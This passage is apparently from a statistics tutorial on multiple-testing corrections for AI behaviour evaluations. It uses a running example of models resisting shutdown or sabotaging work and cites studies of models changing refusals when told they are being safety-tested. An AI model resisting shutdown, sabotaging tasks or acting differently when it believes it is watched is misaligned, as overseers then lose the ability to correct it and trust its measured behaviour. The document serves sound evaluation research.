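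Permutation methods estimate the effect of dependence from the data. The best known comes from Westfall and Young's 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*. Suppose the team scores 50 transcripts from model A and 50 from model B by ten different rules and tests each rule separately. The procedure works as follows.

1. Compute the ten p-values from the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the 100 transcripts, keeping all ten scores of a transcript together.
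3. Recompute the ten p-values and record only the smallest.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
5. Choose the largest cut-off that the recorded minimum meets in no more than 5% of shuffles, and apply it to the real p-values.

Shuffling destroys any real difference between A and B but preserves the agreement among the scoring rules. For each shuffle, researchers can record the largest test statistic instead of the smallest p-value. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan analysis, explains that this is enough because a family contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic crosses the threshold. The corrected p-value for any one test is then the share of shuffles in which the largest statistic is at least as large as the one observed for that test, as *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* sets out.

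If all ten scoring rules classify every transcript alike, the smallest p-value in each shuffle is the p-value of one test, and the method makes no correction. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, show that when tests form independent blocks and agree perfectly within each block, the ideal cut-off is close to 0.05 divided by the number of blocks. Ten rules in two such blocks would need a cut-off of about 0.025, five times Bonferroni's. They also prove that when there are very many tests, few real effects and dependence only within small blocks, no other method that applies one cut-off to every test can do appreciably better than Westfall-Young at the same family-wise error rate.

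Shuffling gives weak control as long as the labels are interchangeable when A and B are alike. It gives strong control if, in addition, the p-values for the true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true, a condition called subset pivotality. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this condition holds when each p-value depends only on the labels and on one outcome, as with the ten scoring rules. Fisher's exact test is one of their examples.

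The condition can fail if the team tests the 15 pairs by shuffling transcripts among all six models. If one model resists very often, shuffling would spread its resisting transcripts among the other five, so the shuffled comparisons of A with B would no longer resemble comparisons between two models that are alike.

### Six models on 1,497 shared questions

Mandujano Reyes (August 2026) gives the clearest worked example with language models. The study simulated four equal models answering the same 400 questions and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Bonferroni's correction for the six pairwise comparisons reduced the family-wise error rate from 0.192 to 0.042.

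Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. He chose models with similar scores, so that the ranking was in doubt. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 to 29.1% for Mistral-7B-v0.1.

He recommends starting with an omnibus test, a single test of the null hypothesis that all the models have the same average score. Its statistic, F, is the variation between the models' averages divided by the variation that remains after allowing for models and questions. In the simulation, this test had a false-positive rate of 0.052. On the real data it gave F = 4.45 and p = 0.00048, so at least one model differs from the others, but the test can't show which one.

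An omnibus test gives only weak control of errors about particular pairs. If five models are alike and the sixth is very different, the omnibus test will nearly always be significant, and uncorrected tests among the five will produce false positives at their usual rate. The pairwise tests that follow therefore still need a correction.

The omnibus result is strong because the test paired the models' answers by question. All six models answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to lower every model's score. Pairing removes this shared variation. When Mandujano Reyes ignored which question each answer belonged to, F fell to 2.90 and the p-value rose to 0.013. Because answers are either right or wrong, he checked the result with Friedman's test, which uses only the models' ranks on each question, and again obtained p = 0.00048.

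Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 0.05 level, whether or not the tests were paired. Three of these differences remained significant under either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. A leaderboard based on uncorrected tests would therefore have shown two differences for which the evidence was too weak.

Clustering has the opposite effect to pairing and increases the standard error. Questions on one subject resemble one another, so a hundred of them can give less information about a model than a hundred unrelated questions. In a separate simulation, ignoring clusters made the standard error of one model's average too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1, depending on how many questions each cluster contained and how closely they were related.

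To account for both pairing and clustering, Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from subjects and how much from individual questions. His first version, which included only subjects, gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. This was close to the unpaired value because the regression left out the question-by-question comparison. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error to 0.0130, compared with 0.0128 for the simple paired test.

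The paired tests put Mistral-7B-v0.1 significantly ahead of Yi-6B after correction. In the full mixed model the difference was no longer significant, because its p-value of 0.0034 was just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Both analyses are defensible, as Mandujano Reyes notes, and the evidence is practically the same in each.

Bonferroni's method also made the result more fragile than necessary. Two other pairs had already passed, so Holm's procedure would have compared the third with 0.05/13 = 0.0038, and the pair would have remained significant under either model. Readers can recognise a borderline case if they see the p-value and the cut-off rather than only a star for significance. No correction accounts for choosing between the two models based on which one gives the better answer.

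In a grid of behaviour rates, scenarios take the place of questions. Comparing A with B within each scenario is a paired comparison. Clustering matters once the team pools its results, because 50 runs of one scenario provide much less information about a model's general tendency than one run of each of 50 scenarios.

### What correction costs when events are rare

Corrections reduce power, which is already low in tests on rare behaviours. With 50 runs per model, a single comparison is significant if one model resists in at least six runs and the other in none. If that comparison is one of 15, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0033 and the difference must be at least nine runs against none. If it is one of 300, the difference must be at least 13 runs (26%) against none.

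If the true rates are 10% and 2%, correcting for 15 comparisons cuts the power from 19% to about 2%, and correcting for 300 cuts it to less than 0.1%. The table also gives the approximate number of runs per cell the team would need to detect this difference with 80% power.

| Comparisons in the family | Bonferroni cut-off | Resisting runs needed in 50, against none | Runs per cell for 80% power |
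|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 160 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 9 | 275 |
| 300 | 0.00017 | 13 | 400 |

At 400 runs per cell, the grid of 120 cells needs 48,000 transcripts, eight times the team's budget. Most of that increase does not come from multiple testing, since a single comparison already needs 160 runs per cell. Going from one comparison to 300 multiplies the runs needed by only 2.5, because p-values for a real difference fall very fast as data accumulate. A team with enough runs for a properly powered single comparison is therefore closer to having enough for the corrected grid than the cut-offs suggest.

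Teams that can't do more runs can stop correcting for tests that could never have reached significance. If two cells contain only four resisting transcripts between them, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.12, so the comparison can't produce a false positive at any cut-off below that. *Higher-order genetic interaction discovery with network-based biological priors* describes Tarone's method, which uses this property of tests such as Fisher's to improve on Bonferroni.

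Suppose that only 15 of the team's 300 comparisons contain nine or more resisting transcripts. The other 285 could not reach a p-value of 0.0033 however their resisting transcripts were split between the two models, so the team can divide the 5% by 15 instead of 300. This is valid because the team counts both models' resisting transcripts together, without looking at which model resisted. In a grid where most rates are near 2%, a pair of cells will contain about two resisting transcripts on average, so the divisor can be much smaller than the total number of comparisons. Tarone's method doesn't account for dependence between tests, but *Network-guided search for genetic heterogeneity between gene pairs* combines it with Westfall and Young's shuffling, which does.

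Power losses of this size explain much of the resistance to correction. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that these losses led many researchers to ignore multiple testing altogether. They give the example of a cancer trial that compared 18 outcomes and reported all six that had p-values below 0.05. At the 5% level, Bonferroni's correction would have kept two of the six, while Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would have kept four.

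### Choosing which rate to limit

Benjamini and Hochberg suggest limiting the family-wise error rate when one false positive is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. Their example is a set of new treatments tested against a standard one, from which doctors will choose only one. A developer faces the same problem if it compares five models with its current one and plans to deploy one that is shown to resist shutdown less. If the chosen model's advantage is a false positive, correct findings about the other models don't help the developer.

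The false discovery rate suits screening, where researchers follow up the hits and a false hit wastes some effort. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of chemists who test many compounds for possible drugs. Benjamini and Yekutieli add that a screen may reasonably accept a false discovery rate above the usual 5%.

Of the 300 comparisons between models, 30 involve real differences. Suppose each test would have 80% power without correction. If the tests were independent and their statistics approximately normal, the team could expect roughly these results.

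| Procedure | Real differences found, of 30 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24 | 13.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 12 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 5 | 0.05 |

The 20% level looks like a good choice for a screen. Compared with no correction, the team misses four more real differences but avoids nine or ten wasted follow-ups. It can then rerun the 24 or so hits on fresh transcripts, with enough runs for a strict test. Because the team then needs to limit the family-wise error rate over only those 24, it can use a cut-off of about 0.002 instead of 0.00017.

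Controlling the false discovery rate has an advantage only when there are enough strong effects to find. If the tests have only 50% power before correction, Bonferroni's method and Benjamini and Hochberg's at 5% will each find one or two of the 30 differences. Benjamini and Hochberg's thresholds loosen only as more tests produce small p-values, and very few do when effects are weak. Tests of rare behaviours with 50 runs per cell have this little power or less, and no choice of correction will make up for it.

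Researchers can also report findings at two levels of confidence. Gong and Wen found 11 associations that were significant before correction, two of which remained significant after Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. They presented those two as confirmatory and the other nine as exploratory patterns that could not support a conclusion by themselves. This keeps the weaker results available for retesting without presenting them as established.

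Presenting a single result on its own can mislead if it comes from a list that met only the false-discovery standard. Benjamini and Hochberg's medical example comes close to this. A trial of two treatments for heart attacks compared 15 outcomes, and the p-value for a reduction in deaths was 0.0095. That misses Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033, but their procedure includes it as the last of four findings, and they conclude that doctors can support the claim about deaths with appropriate confidence. But the procedure limits the average share of false findings in a list to 5%, not the chance that a particular finding is false. The reduction in deaths had the weakest evidence of the four findings, and doctors would be most likely to act on it. A claim that important needs a family-wise correction or a second trial.

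## Which tests form one family, and whether to correct at all

Every correction depends on the number of tests in the family, and researchers choose that number. No formula determines whether a family should be one scenario, one model or a whole paper. A team can follow Holm's procedure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on how it defines the family.

### One result in five families

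Suppose that, under one system prompt in one scenario, model A resists shutdown in 10 of 50 runs and model B in none. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0012. Whether the difference is still significant after a Bonferroni correction depends on which other tests the team includes in the same family.

| Family | Tests | Cut-off | Is 0.0012 significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This comparison alone | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
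| One hypothesis: A against B in all 20 combinations of prompt and scenario | 20 | 0.0025 | Yes |
| One scenario: all 15 pairs of models under 4 prompts | 60 | 0.0008 | No |
| One model: A against 5 others in 20 combinations | 100 | 0.0005 | No |
| Whole paper: all comparisons of models and of prompts, under both scoring rules | 960 | 0.00005 | No |

If the team treats each scenario as its own family, the chance of a false positive is at most 5% within a scenario but up to 25% across all five. With one family for each of the 15 pairs of models, the overall chance could reach 75%. Only treating all the paper's comparisons as one family keeps the chance of any false positive in the paper to at most 5%, and A would then have to resist in at least 14 of its 50 runs to differ significantly from a model that never resisted. The team could shrink that family by publishing the comparisons of system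 prompts separately, but the evidence on A and B would be the same.

Families drawn per model also overlap, since the comparison of A with B belongs to both A's family and B's. Holm's divisor shrinks as other tests in the family reach significance, so the same p-value could be significant in one family and not in the other.

Adding tests to a family makes Bonferroni's correction stricter, but it can make Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure more lenient. Suppose the smallest of 20 p-values is 0.02 and the other 19 are above 0.05. At a false discovery rate of 0.05, the latter procedure yields no findings, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0025. Now suppose a team adds 20 comparisons where everyone expected a difference, and all have p-values below 0.001. The p-value of 0.02 then ranks 21st of 40, so its threshold rises to 0.026 and it passes.

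Some families go unnoticed because software runs all the tests in one command. An analysis of variance with model, prompt and scenario as factors runs seven tests, for three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. If the tests were independent and no effects existed, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 30%. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) reviewed the 819 papers that six psychology journals published in 2010 and found that researchers who used this kind of analysis almost never corrected for the multiple tests.

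### Claims that need one success and claims that need all

The claim should determine which tests form one family. This is the central point of *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024). In Rubin's example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes towards biology, chemistry and physics. If the researcher will claim a gender difference in attitudes to science when any of the three tests is significant, there are three chances to be wrong. The probability of a false claim is 14% with a cut-off of 0.05 and independent tests, so the claim needs a correction over all three tests.

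If a claim requires every test to succeed, the team can run each test at 0.05, however many there are. For example, the claim that A resists more than B in all five scenarios is false if even one scenario has no difference. The team would then make the false claim only if the test for that scenario gave a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, requiring every test to succeed lowers power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all five succeed in only 33% of experiments.

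Most papers list the particular models, prompts or scenarios that differ, and so make neither claim. Rubin, citing Perneger (1998) among others, argues that a test corrected for the "any one" claim supports only that claim, not a claim about which subject shows the difference. That is right for an omnibus test but seems too strict for Holm's procedure, which has strong control, so a team that uses it has at most a 5% chance of putting any false difference on its list. Statisticians disagree about whether a list needs that guarantee.

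### How recent studies drew the line

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that corrects over every pair of models, including pairs the user never mentions. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. A ranking encourages readers to compare neighbours, but he corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, each with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.065. One of these was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

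Correcting for all 36 gaps is right if someone picks out gaps after seeing the ranking, but here it made no difference. The other 33 gaps are all wider and pass easily, so Holm's divisors have fallen to 3, 2 and 1 by the time the procedure reaches the doubtful three, just as they would in a family of eight. The choice of error rate mattered more. An ordinary test of two proportions gives the three gaps p-values between 0.01 and 0.03, and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would pass them all, because its thresholds are close to 0.05 when nearly all the other gaps are significant. Neither correction accounts for the choice of MMLU from among the benchmarks in the source table, or the possibility that developers measured their own models in different ways.

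A narrower family, containing only one model's tests, suits a claim about that model. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models have consistent preferences by rewriting each of 100 statements in seven versions, from least to most desirable. A model with coherent preferences should choose the more desirable versions more often when every version is compared with the same alternatives. For each statement, the study tested whether a version's position in this order predicted choices that were not used to fit the regression. It applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure separately to each model's 100 tests, and 95.1% of the tests across 16 models passed.

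This controls the false discovery rate for each model but does not separately control it for the pooled 95.1% or for differences between models. So many statements passed that false discoveries are unlikely to change the total much. But the design depends on using this lenient error rate. Ajayi and colleagues computed each p-value from 200 random shuffles, so the smallest possible value was 1/201, or about 0.005. Holm's procedure requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less for its first finding among 100 tests, so it could never have reported any. Even under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, at least ten statements in a model had to reach the minimum before any could pass.

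The study also reports that, on average across models, 77.2% of each model's 3,000 preference curves showed a rising trend with p < 0.05. A claim about that percentage needs no correction, since no more than 5% of curves without a trend should reach that threshold by chance. A more serious problem is that the p-values are probably too small. Each point on a curve came from 20 choices at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its answer, and the trend test treats those near-copies as separate evidence. Grouping the tests into different families would not fix this.

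Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, grouped their tests by claim. They scored whether a model's ordinary answers resemble its step-by-step answers more than its direct ones. They had 16 results, from two models, two hardware set-ups and four sets of questions, and named these the primary family because the paper's main claims rest on them. They put 24 checks that leave out part of the score into a second family, and corrected separately within each sweep over 63 versions of the score. In the sweeps on the main maths questions, Holm's procedure reduced the share of significant versions from 84–91% to 65–84%.

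Seven of the 16 primary results were significant before correction and six after it. The one that lost significance came from a control task, single-step arithmetic, where a valid measure should score near zero. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461, so correction helped the researchers by removing a result that counted against their measure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant control does not show that the score is zero. All eight control scores were above zero. They are far from independent, because the same models answered the same questions on both set-ups, but the consistent direction is still worth noting, and a correction applied result by result can't detect it. The three groups also leave out the tests of single features and of short, medium and long answers. They also don't account for the decision to make a length-adjusted score the primary one, which the control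 results motivated.

The more families a study has, the more likely it is to produce a false positive somewhere, even if it corrects within each family. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest example in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They told four models, in English and five Indian languages, that they were taking a safety test, and measured how often the models refused requests. Each question produces a family of 24 tests, one for each model in each language, and the study applied Holm's procedure within each family. Including its regressions, the study has 230 tests in 19 families. If no effects existed and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 62%. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the families reuse the same responses.

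The published counts show how a wider family would have changed the results. Three families of 24 tests each compare one pair of instructions: the safety-test notice against no notice on harmful requests, the same pair on harmless requests, and a notice that a safety team reviews the logs against a notice of ordinary logging. Treated as separate families, they yield 23, 3 and 4 significant results. Holm's procedure over all 72 tests would yield 21, 3 and 2, so four of the 30 significant results depend on the study's use of three families instead of one.

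The comparison of the two logging notices also shows how a correction can hide a general pattern. Refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 4.6 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). Eleven of the increases were significant before correction but only four after it, so a reader of the corrected list might conclude that the effect occurs only in a few special cases. A single test of the average needs no correction and is a much better way to check for a general effect than 24 separate tests.

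### The case against routine correction

If a team runs independent tests of 20 hypotheses at the 0.05 level and no effects exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, though the chance for each hypothesis is still 5%. Rubin argues that only the 5% matters to someone asking about one of the hypotheses, even if the study ran millions of tests. He cites about twenty works by other researchers in support, including Rothman (1990) and Greenland (2021). On this view, a reader who wants to know whether model A resists more than model B has no reason to care how many other models the team tested.

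In a well-known xkcd cartoon, scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and find one only for green. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) supposes that the p-value for green was 0.003, which would be encouraging by itself but misses the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0025. Not correcting is appealing here because testing the other colours doesn't change the data on green jelly beans.

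Opponents of routine correction also object to the null hypothesis behind it. The family-wise error rate is often explained using the case in which there are no true differences, but few researchers believe that six models from different developers all resist shutdown at exactly the same rate. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, doubt that any difference is ever exactly zero. They worry instead about claims that have the wrong sign or badly misjudge the size of an effect. This is a fair criticism of how statisticians define a false positive, but searching through many comparisons can still produce misleading results. If the true rates are 2.0% and 2.1%, significant results are about as rare as if the rates were equal, but nearly half of them point the wrong way and all of them greatly exaggerate the size of the gap.

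Correction also makes tests miss more real effects. Rubin calls it inconsistent to correct for a whole family and then make claims only about individual hypotheses, because researchers lose power in exchange for a guarantee about the family that they never use. This loss is large for rare behaviours, where power is already low.

These arguments are persuasive when the team names its hypothesis before seeing the data, but much weaker when the hypothesis comes out of a search. In the cartoon, the newspaper reports green jelly beans because green was the colour that worked, and it would have reported purple just as readily. If no colour causes acne, each test still has a 5% error rate, but 64% of such studies produce a false headline. By Rubin's own criterion, the headline seems to need a correction, since a success with any of the 20 colours would have produced one. With a p-value of 0.003,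 the finding is still fairly strong after correction, because the chance that at least one of 20 colours gives a p-value that low by luck is 5.8%, close to the usual 5%.

The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. A team that names one or two comparisons in advance can test each at 0.05, but a team that picks the most striking of 300 should correct for all 300, even if it reports only one. Listing every test with its raw p-value, along with the total number of tests, also helps because readers can then correct for whichever family suits their question. Gelman and colleagues note that researchers already do something similar informally when they remark that 20 tests at 0.05 should produce about one significant result by chance.

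### When the missed effect is a dangerous one

Missing a real effect is more harmful when the effect is a tendency to resist shutdown or sabotage work. In the earlier example of 300 comparisons with 80% power, Bonferroni's correction removes about 13 false alarms but also 19 real findings. If we count only these two consequences, the correction is worthwhile when a missed difference is less than about 0.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at 20% misses far fewer real differences, and it is worthwhile when a missed difference is less than about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

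A false alarm in an internal screen means some extra reading and perhaps another 50 runs. Missing a tendency to sabotage could do far more harm than two or three false alarms. A developer looking for dangerous behaviour should therefore keep its first screen lenient, or leave it uncorrected, and save the strict test for the reruns. A public accusation against a named model needs a stricter standard than an internal screen, because a false one harms the model's developer and makes the next warning easier to ignore.

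A false positive does more harm than a missed effect when the claim is reassuring, as when a developer deploys a new model because it seems to resist shutdown less than the old one. Missing a real improvement only delays the new model, so strict correction makes sense. Strict correction makes much less sense for controls and side effects, where a significant result is the warning. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the safety-test notice significantly raised refusals of harmless requests in only 3 of 24 combinations after correction, yet the average rise was 3.9 points, so the other 21 results don't show that the notice had no side effect.

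The same goes for the 10 runs out of 50 in which model A resisted. When all the paper's tests are treated as one family, A does not differ significantly from B, but anyone can still read the ten transcripts in which A resisted.

### Pulling noisy cells towards the average

Gelman and colleagues would change the estimates instead of the significance cut-offs. Their example is a programme of home visits and child care for premature and low-birth-weight infants, tested at eight sites. Seven sites showed a significant effect on test scores without correction, five with Bonferroni's correction, and six with Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure. All three analyses use the same estimate for each site, without adjusting it for the results at the other sites.

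A multilevel model treats the eight true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread from all the sites together. It then moves each site's estimate towards the average, which is called partial pooling or shrinkage. The less data a site has, the further its estimate moves. Gelman and colleagues demonstrate this by cutting one site's sample from 138 children to 30 and then raising it to 300 by resampling.

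For rates of behaviour the calculation is short. Suppose the 120 cells of the invented grid average one resisting run in 50, or 2%. If every cell had the same true rate, luck alone would give the counts a standard deviation of about 1.0 runs. Suppose it is in fact 1.2, which suggests that the true rates vary a little. A beta distribution, a standard way to describe how proportions vary, fits these two numbers when its parameters are 2 and 98. Beta(2, 98) has an average of 2% and puts 95% of cells between about 0.2% and 5.5%. In the calculation it acts like 100 extra runs, two of which showed resistance. A cell with x resisting runs out of n then has the estimate

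(x + 2) / (n + 100)

The estimate for a cell with five cases in 50 runs is 7/150, or 4.7%, instead of 10%. This is a weighted average, with one third of the weight on the cell's own 10% and two thirds on the grid's 2%.

| Resisting runs | Observed rate | Estimate with Beta(2, 98) | Estimate with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| 50 of 500 | 10% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
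| 20 of 50 | 40% | 14.7% | 40.4% |

The estimate needs no further correction for the number of cells. If the distribution is right, the average true rate among all cells that show five cases in 50 is 4.7%. Picking one of those cells because it looks alarming doesn't change that average. The earlier adjustment for the winner's curse used the same reasoning.

Partial pooling also suits decisions where one kind of error is worse than the other, because it gives a probability rather than a yes-or-no result. Before the runs, a cell had about a 4% chance of a true rate above 5%. After five cases in 50 runs, that chance is about 38%. A team worried about missing dangerous behaviour could rerun every cell where the chance exceeds 10%, including this one. Fisher's test comparing this cell with one that had no cases gives a p-value of 0.056, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

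In Garg and colleagues' comparison of logging notices, sampling noise explains about half of the variation between the 24 increases, according to a rough calculation from their counts. Partial pooling would lower the largest increase from 10.6 points to between 7 and 8 and raise the smallest from 1.0 to about 3. A reader would then see a moderate increase in nearly all 24 cases, somewhat larger in some than in others, rather than four effects and twenty non-effects.

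All of this depends on the prior, the distribution towards which the model pulls its estimates. A flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives no protection because it pulls towards 50%. It turns five cases in 50 into 11.5%, which is higher than the observed rate. A prior learned from the grid is better but uncertain. With 120 cells, the standard deviation of the counts could easily be off by 0.1 by chance, and the only evidence for real variation here is a difference of 0.2. A full Bayesian analysis allows for that uncertainty, whereas treating Beta(2, 98) as known makes the results look too precise.

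Pooling can also hide a model that behaves differently from the others. Suppose five models resist 2% of the time and the sixth resists 10% of the time under every prompt and in every scenario. A single distribution fitted to all 120 cells would pull the estimate for the sixth model's typical cell from 10% to about 7%. Choosing which cells to pool therefore raises the same problem as choosing which tests form a family. Giving each model its own average fixes this, because the sixth model's cells are then pulled towards 10%, its average over 1,000 runs. Gelman and colleagues allow for this by pulling estimates towards a regression's predictions instead of one common average. Järviniemi and colleagues also used a Bayesian regression for their much larger grid.

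A separate average for each model doesn't help if the danger lies in one cell, such as a single prompt that triggers sabotage. With a Beta(2, 98) prior learned from the other cells, a cell with 20 cases in 50 runs gets an estimate of 14.7%, which is far too low for something that happened in 40% of runs. Under that prior, 20 cases in 50 would almost never happen, so the result is strong evidence that the cell doesn't belong with the others. The team should estimate it separately, from new runs, or use a prior that allows a few cells to have very high rates.

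## Analysis choices made after the results are seen

Every correction described so far starts from a count of tests, so none of them adjusts the result of a team that ran only one comparison, such as model A against model B under a single prompt. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that such a team can still have a multiple comparisons problem if different data would have led it to run a different test.

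### One test that depended on the data

Suppose a team expects models to resist shutdown more when the system prompt tells them to finish every task. After seeing that the resistance rates with and without this instruction differ most among its three largest models, the team tests the effect in those models. It can explain the choice by saying that perhaps only a capable model can infer that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task. If the difference had been largest among the three smallest models, the team could have explained that too, because developers may give large models more safety training.

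The team runs one test in either case. But if the prompt has no effect and the team always tests the group with the wider gap, it has two chances of a false positive. With exact 5% tests on separate transcripts, its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the team would also have chosen between hostile and ordinary scenarios based on which showed the wider gap, it has four groups to choose from and a false-positive rate of 18.5%.

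Gelman and Loken express the difference using y for the data, T for the test statistic, and φ for all the choices that define an analysis, such as which runs to exclude and which groups to compare.

| Procedure | Statistic | How the team chooses φ |
|---|---|---|
| Planned test | T(y; φ) | Before seeing the data |
| Forking paths | T(y; φ(y)) | In the light of the data, then runs one test |
| Fishing | T(y; φ_best(y)) | Runs several tests and reports the best |

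A test chosen after the results are seen is unplanned, even if the researchers didn't try many analyses in search of a significant result. Researchers often answer this criticism by saying that they didn't, and that may well be true.

Gelman and Loken point out that a p-value depends on analyses that nobody ran. It describes how often chance would produce such a result in other data sets, so calculating it requires knowing what the researchers would have done with those data sets. Gelman and Loken concede that this is paradoxical, and criticising a study on these grounds can seem unfair. Researchers can also reply that a paper should report what they found, whatever they expected. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but a researcher who gives this reply can no longer claim that chance would produce such a finding less than 5% of the time.

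Two psychology studies from 2013 show how natural such choices feel. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, were three times as likely to wear red or pink as women on any other day of the cycle. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both papers appeared in the same journal, so either team could have cited the literature for the other's choice. A difference in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted Beall and Tracy's theory. Gelman and Loken accept that Beall and Tracy were not fishing for a significant result, but still regard the result as exploratory.

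Some forks look unrelated to the hypothesis. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a questionnaire item if it makes the scale less reliable in the current sample. Similarly, a team testing a language model might drop a scenario because two judge models often disagreed about it. With another batch of transcripts, the team might have kept that scenario and got a different result.

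### Neighbouring practices

In p-hacking, researchers try several analyses and keep one because it is significant. A team might score its transcripts by the strict rule, get a p-value of 0.056, switch to the broad rule, get 0.027, and report only the second result. In selective reporting, researchers leave out results they have already obtained. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, imagines researchers who report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that they also tested Claude and Gemini.

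Optional stopping means checking the results during data collection and stopping once they are significant. For example, a team with a p-value of 0.056 after 50 runs per model adds ten runs at a time until the value falls below 0.05. Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a pattern found in the data as a prediction. A team might expect threats of deletion to raise resistance, find no such effect, and notice that resistance was higher when the email arrived on a Friday. It might then write in the introduction that it predicted a Friday effect.

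A forking path can arise even when researchers have a good reason for their choice and disclose it, as Singh and colleagues did. They made a length-adjusted score their primary measure because of their control results, and different control results might have led them to choose another score.

FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* distinguishes forking paths from p-hacking and fishing by intention. For a reader, it is more useful to distinguish them by whether a complete list of tests would reveal the problem. Such a list would expose p-hacking and selective reporting, because it would include the unreported results. A team that took a forking path may have run only one test, so the list would not show that the choice of test depended on the data.

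### The simulation of 2011

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much a few open choices raise the false-positive rate. For each kind of flexibility, they simulated 15,000 random samples, each with two groups of 20 and no true difference between them. They analysed each sample in every way the flexibility allowed and counted how often at least one analysis was significant. The second column gives a rough equivalent in a model experiment.

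| Choice left open | Equivalent in a model experiment | False positives at 0.05 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two correlated outcomes, or their average | Two scoring rules | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| B. Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | More runs per cell | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | Adjusting for scenario type | 11.7% | 2.7% |
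| D. Three conditions, any two or all of them reported | Dropping a system prompt | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B | | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each choice alone does little harm, but all four together make a false positive more likely than not. A stricter cut-off doesn't solve the problem, since a researcher who uses all four still gets p < 0.01 in more than a fifth of studies with no real effect.

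Optional stopping produces more false positives when researchers check often. In a separate simulation, a researcher started with ten observations per group, tested again after each additional one, and stopped at 50 if the result was still not significant. The false-positive rate was 22.1%. Starting with 20 observations and checking after every ten reduced the rate to 11.5%, still more than twice the nominal 5%.

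Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to reach the impossible conclusion that hearing a song made people younger. They reported that, among 20 students, those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a control song (p = 0.040). In their full account, they tested 34 students, used a third song, asked about a dozen other questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The reported analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

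The 60.7% applies to a researcher who studies an effect that doesn't exist and exploits all four choices. It doesn't show how many researchers do so or how many of the effects they study are real. The simulation therefore can't establish that most published results in psychology are false positives, although *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) says the article shook the field because it suggested they could be. The figures also come from t-tests on normally distributed data. They should carry over fairly well to average scores from a judge model, but Fisher's exact test on small counts starts from a much lower error rate.

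### Forks that language models add

A team studying language models can change almost everything about its subjects, while a psychologist who wants different participants has to recruit them. Vaccaro lists 31 choices in seven groups, from selecting the model to reporting the results.

Researchers make several of these choices before they have a transcript to score. A team that sees no effect in one model can switch to another model or a newer version of the same one. It can reword the prompt, which can matter a great deal. In *PropensityBench*, a neutral tool name could nearly quadruple the rate of misuse. The team can also change the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word fragment. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same response to the same prompt, so its resistance rate for that prompt tends to be close to 0 or 100%, while higher temperatures allow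 rates in between.

A research team has to decide which responses are valid. Software often reruns the prompt when a response is in the wrong format. If a model breaks the format mostly when it protests against being shut down, these retries will remove much of that resistance from the data.

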